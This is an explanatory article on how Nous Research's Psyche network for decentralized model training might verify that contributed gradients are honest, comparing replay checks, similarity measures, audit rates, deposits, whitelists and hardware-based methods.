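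Evidence of a run in 2026 is much harder to find. A list of topics on Nous Research's forum extends to the end of January 2026, but its newest Psyche announcement is from October 2025. Lidin and colleagues still called Consilience "ongoing" in March 2026, but they may have relied on an earlier description from Nous Research, which had already moved on from that run.

Nous Research has stayed active. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, reports new funding for a product that uses finished models. In November, Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presented a post-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Psyche could probably have done this post-training, since it had already handled a larger model with Hermes 4.3, but the release alone isn't evidence of a new Psyche run.

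## Checking that a contributed gradient is honest

A witness report shows only that client C's result arrived. Solana's validators agree that witness B reported the delivery, but they don't have the result itself, so they can't tell whether C computed it or invented it.

In January 2025, Nous Research wrote that incentives on the testnet would motivate GPU owners "while ensuring the integrity of the work being performed". By May, the company acknowledged that it had a theoretical model for verification but that "a practical implementation is still an open problem." LambdaClass wrote that selected nodes "should recompute" another node's training, and that methods for comparing the results were still "being explored".

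There is no sign of a working check since then. When Nous Research announced the runs that followed Consilience, it listed improvements to the code but didn't mention verification. In the Psyche Foundation's code repository, *nousnet*, the developers write only that Psyche "seeks to enable" collaboration between untrusted parties.

### Repeating another client's work

Training a model twice from different random starting parameters gives two different but valid models, so there is no single correct final model to compare against. But as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, a few training steps from a fixed starting point on fixed data are reproducible, apart from rounding. Nous Research's proposal relies on this by having a second client, the checker, repeat client C's work for a step and test whether the two results are similar enough.

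The checker can work out from the seed which hundred texts C had to train on, and it already has nearly the same parameters as C. But it doesn't have C's momentum, which still includes contributions from texts C processed many steps ago. A checker with a different history could pick quite different components after training on the same texts, even if both clients were honest.

Nous Research reasons that two nodes "given the same data to train over will produce similar results". That is true of gradients, but DisTrO results will be similar only if the momentum matches too. C's momentum has as many numbers as the model, so fetching it would be as slow as downloading the whole model again. The checker could instead train on all the same texts as C from the moment C joins, but then it would contribute nothing new to the model. Nous Research doesn't explain in its post how it would get around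 this.

Psyche would have to pick the checker after C had announced the hash of its result. Otherwise, C could know before it started that nobody would check step 200, and cheat in that step without being caught. The checker could also just copy C's result. To prevent this, the checker could post a hash of its own result, mixed with a secret number, before downloading C's. If the two results disagree, nobody knows which is wrong, so at least one more client has to repeat the work.

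### Why honest results differ

Two honest clients with the same data, parameters and momentum rarely get exactly the same numbers, because of the rounding that also makes their copies of the model drift apart. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its additions, and training repeats such additions billions of times. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

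*Hawkeye* (2026) traces much of the problem to Tensor Cores, the parts of Nvidia's GPUs that multiply matrices. Details such as their rounding method and order of addition are unspecified. Two types of GPU can therefore give different results, and so can a single GPU if it schedules the work differently. In Psyche, clients' copies of the model also drift slightly apart, which adds to the differences.

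Compression can then turn a tiny difference into an obvious one. Suppose each client sends the 32 largest components of a block, and C's 32nd and 33rd are almost equal. A rounding error can swap them, so that C and the checker report different positions. Rounding should almost never flip a sign, because the components a client sends are its largest and are usually far from zero. A wrong sign is therefore probably much stronger evidence of cheating, or of a broken GPU, than a wrong position.

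Nous Research calls exact matching "difficult (but not impossible)". Software can force every machine to add and round in the same way, but that slows training. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared one such system with their own, which tolerates small differences and adds 14.3% to the computation. The exact-replay system added 4.75 times as much, which suggests about 68% added computation.

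### The three measures of similarity

Nous Research proposes three measures for comparing results. Suppose each client sends four components from a block, as 1-bit results, so that each component is just a position and a sign:

| | Positions | Signs at 3, 17 and 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Client C | 3, 17, 42, 88 | +1, −1, +1 |
| Checker | 3, 17, 42, 90 | +1, +1, +1 |

The **Jaccard index** is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either, so identical sets score 1. C and the checker share three of the five positions that appear in either set, so their index is 0.6.

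The **Hamming distance** between two lists of equal length is the number of positions where they differ. The signs differ only at position 17, so the distance is 1.

The **Manhattan distance** between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding entries. These lists differ only at position 17, where the difference is |−1 − 1| = 2, so the distance is 2.

According to Nous Research, each measure makes up for weaknesses in the others. One weakness of the Jaccard index is that it ignores signs. A result with all the right positions but every sign reversed would score a perfect 1, even though it would push the model in the wrong direction.

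The case for combining the other two, the Hamming and Manhattan distances, is weaker. Nous Research warns that an attacker could arrange changes that cancel out in the Manhattan distance. Changes can cancel in an ordinary sum of differences, but the Manhattan distance sums absolute differences, which are never negative. And with 1-bit results, each mismatched sign adds 1 to the Hamming distance and 2 to the Manhattan distance, so the Manhattan distance is always twice the Hamming distance and adds no independent check.

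The argument still fails if the comparison covers the whole block, with a 0 wherever a client sent nothing. Positions 88 and 90 then together add 2 to each distance, which makes the Hamming distance 3 and the Manhattan distance 4. But the Jaccard index already reveals how many positions differ, so anyone who has it and the Hamming distance can calculate the Manhattan distance.

Manhattan distance becomes useful when clients send strengths as well as signs. Hamming distance counts strengths of 5.01 and 5.02 as different, just as it does 5.01 and 9.00, even though the first two are practically the same. Because rounding errors would make nearly every number differ slightly between honest clients, the Hamming distance would always be close to its maximum. Psyche could therefore use either distance, depending on whether `quantize_1bit` is on, but has little reason to use both at once.

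### How strict to be

Nous Research wants to set the limits by measuring how much honest nodes normally differ. Suppose clients send 32 components per block and Psyche requires a Jaccard index of at least 0.9 in every block. A block with one swapped position has an index of 31/33, or 0.94, and passes, but a second swap lowers the index to 30/34, or 0.88, and the block fails. This limit would reject honest work if honest clients with different GPUs sometimes differ in two positions.

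Removing a client after one failed check would drive away good participants, because an honest result can occasionally fail. The ten clients in the invented run produce about 5,000 results per epoch. If all ten were honest, Psyche checked 5% of their results, and each check had a 0.1% chance of failing, one of the ten would fail a check about once every four epochs, or every five and a half hours.

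A looser limit makes it easier for dishonest work to pass. Even at 0.9, a dishonest client could choose one component in 32, in every block and at every step. It couldn't make that component stronger, since all 1-bit components count equally, but it could keep pushing in the same direction. 500 such pushes add up to 500 times the size of one, while 500 random errors mostly cancel out and typically add up to only about 22 times (the square root of 500). None of the three measures reveals the difference, because each compares a single pair of results.

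Nous Research recognizes the danger of "subtle and consistent influence by attackers" and says its size needs empirical study. Su and colleagues did such a study for a simpler case, in which a model's owner pays one outside provider to fine-tune it. They replayed honest training on ten types of GPU and recorded how far the gradients differed. Limits on this difference, calibrated on the first 100 steps, rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps across four models.

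Before testing attacks, the researchers tripled the limits to protect honest providers. The system still caught every provider that skipped data, used stale updates, trained at lower precision or tampered with the data. They also tested an attacker that knew the limits and stayed within them, and it never manipulated the model's behaviour as intended. This is encouraging for Psyche because it suggests that the changes needed to do harm can be much larger than honest noise.

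The limits didn't always transfer well between datasets. Even when tripled, limits calibrated on a mathematics dataset rejected 1.1% of honest work on a general one. A network that keeps changing its data mixture would have to recalibrate them.

Su and colleagues also give a reason to doubt Nous Research's measures. They compare the whole distribution of differences, percentile by percentile, because a large change confined to a few parameters can be missed in a single overall number. Nous Research's measures, the Jaccard index, Hamming distance and Manhattan distance, each produce a single number. An older method that used an overall distance between models missed attacks even when the verifier replayed just one step at a time.

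### How much work to repeat

Repeating every result would halve the useful work. In an example from *SENTINEL* (2026), 160 of 320 nodes would train while the other 160 only repeated their work. Random checks take much less computation but miss some cheating. If Psyche repeated a random 5% of the work and every check worked perfectly, a client could send 50 dishonest results and escape detection with probability 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. The chance of catching the client would reach 99% after about 90 dishonest results.

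On average, 19 bad results would get through before the first one was caught. They would already be in the model by then, because clients apply each result two steps after generating it. To undo the damage, the run would have to return to an earlier checkpoint, which would also discard the honest work done since then.

This assumes that a check always detects a dishonest result. If a check detected one only half the time, there would be a 28% chance that all 50 went undetected. A change small enough to stay within the limits would never be detected, even if Psyche repeated all of the work.

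Occasional checks can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. In Su and colleagues' system, the provider puts down a deposit and loses *L* of it if it fails an audit. Cheating doesn't pay if

*L* > [*S* + (1 − *p*)*V*] / (*p* − *η*) − *R*

where *S* is the cost that the cheat saves, *V* is anything else the cheat gains by succeeding, *p* is the chance of catching it, *η* is the chance that an honest provider fails, and *R* is the payment for the job. Suppose the job pays $100, cheating saves $60 and *η* is 0.5%. If audits catch half of all cheats, a $22 penalty is enough. If they catch 5%, it has to be more than $1,230. And if altering the model is worth $1,000 to the cheat, even the 50% audit needs a penalty of more than $1,030.

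Psyche would need something similar before strangers could join, and deposits might not stop someone who cared more about influencing the model than about losing money. The points system that Galaxy Research found in the documentation was still unused, so clients had no earnings to lose either.

### Approved participants

In the meantime, Psyche's main protection is the whitelist of participants that Nous Research planned for the testnet. A data-centre company has contracts and a reputation, and it can't easily return under a new NodeId after being caught. Screening also stops one person from joining with thousands of NodeIds and outvoting everyone else, which would defeat any system that settles disputes by polling more clients.

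A whitelist doesn't detect bad results. An approved company can have a faulty GPU, a dishonest employee or an intruder on its network, and its results would still reach the other clients. The whitelist also means that Nous Research decides who is trustworthy.

*SENTINEL* describes it as common practice to train on trusted machines in a controlled environment until the model stabilizes, and only then admit the public. This protects the early part of a run, but contributions still need checking once the public joins.

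### What other verification methods cost

In principle, a client could attach a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that it did the computation correctly without repeating the work. These proofs are still very slow to produce. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, each update for a model with 40 billion parameters would take about an hour, while a whole step in the invented run takes ten seconds.

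Su and colleagues' system needs far less computation and comes closest to what Nous Research has in mind. During training, the provider saves its parameters and optimizer state at regular intervals. Once it has finished, it posts a Merkle root of these records on a blockchain. After the root is posted, a random draw decides which intervals a committee will replay. Each interval starts where the previous one ended, so the provider can't invent a convenient starting point for the one under audit.

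The 14.3% overhead doesn't include calibration. The method assumes that most committee members are honest and that providers care only about money. It would also need adapting for Psyche, where many clients keep separate momentum and send compressed results. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer state, which is a serious gap for DisTrO because a client's momentum determines what it sends.

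Liu and Sharma have the trainer do more of the work. At every update, a program on the trainer's machine multiplies the model's parameters by a fixed set of vectors to get a much smaller summary. It adds hashes of the summary, the data and the optimizer state to a signed chain of records, and replays random updates to check them. (They call the resulting certificates "witnesses", but these are unrelated to Psyche's witnesses.) For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. However, the practical version assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify the program that signs the records, which is a strong assumption when that program runs on an anonymous client's own computer.

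Special hardware can make this assumption more reasonable. A trusted execution environment is part of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's owner. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides training into blocks that such environments can recompute separately, so a checker could spread the work over several of them. Su and colleagues caution that the protection depends on the hardware's isolation, and that researchers have found weaknesses in it.

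*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) also uses a trusted environment, and comes closest to dealing with small, persistent influence. An ordinary GPU computes the gradients, and the trusted environment then secretly picks a random sample to recompute. It also keeps running totals of the deviations that its tolerance might have let through, and certifies the model only if they stay within set limits. Psyche could similarly limit each client's total deviation over an epoch, so that a client couldn't use its full tolerance at every step.
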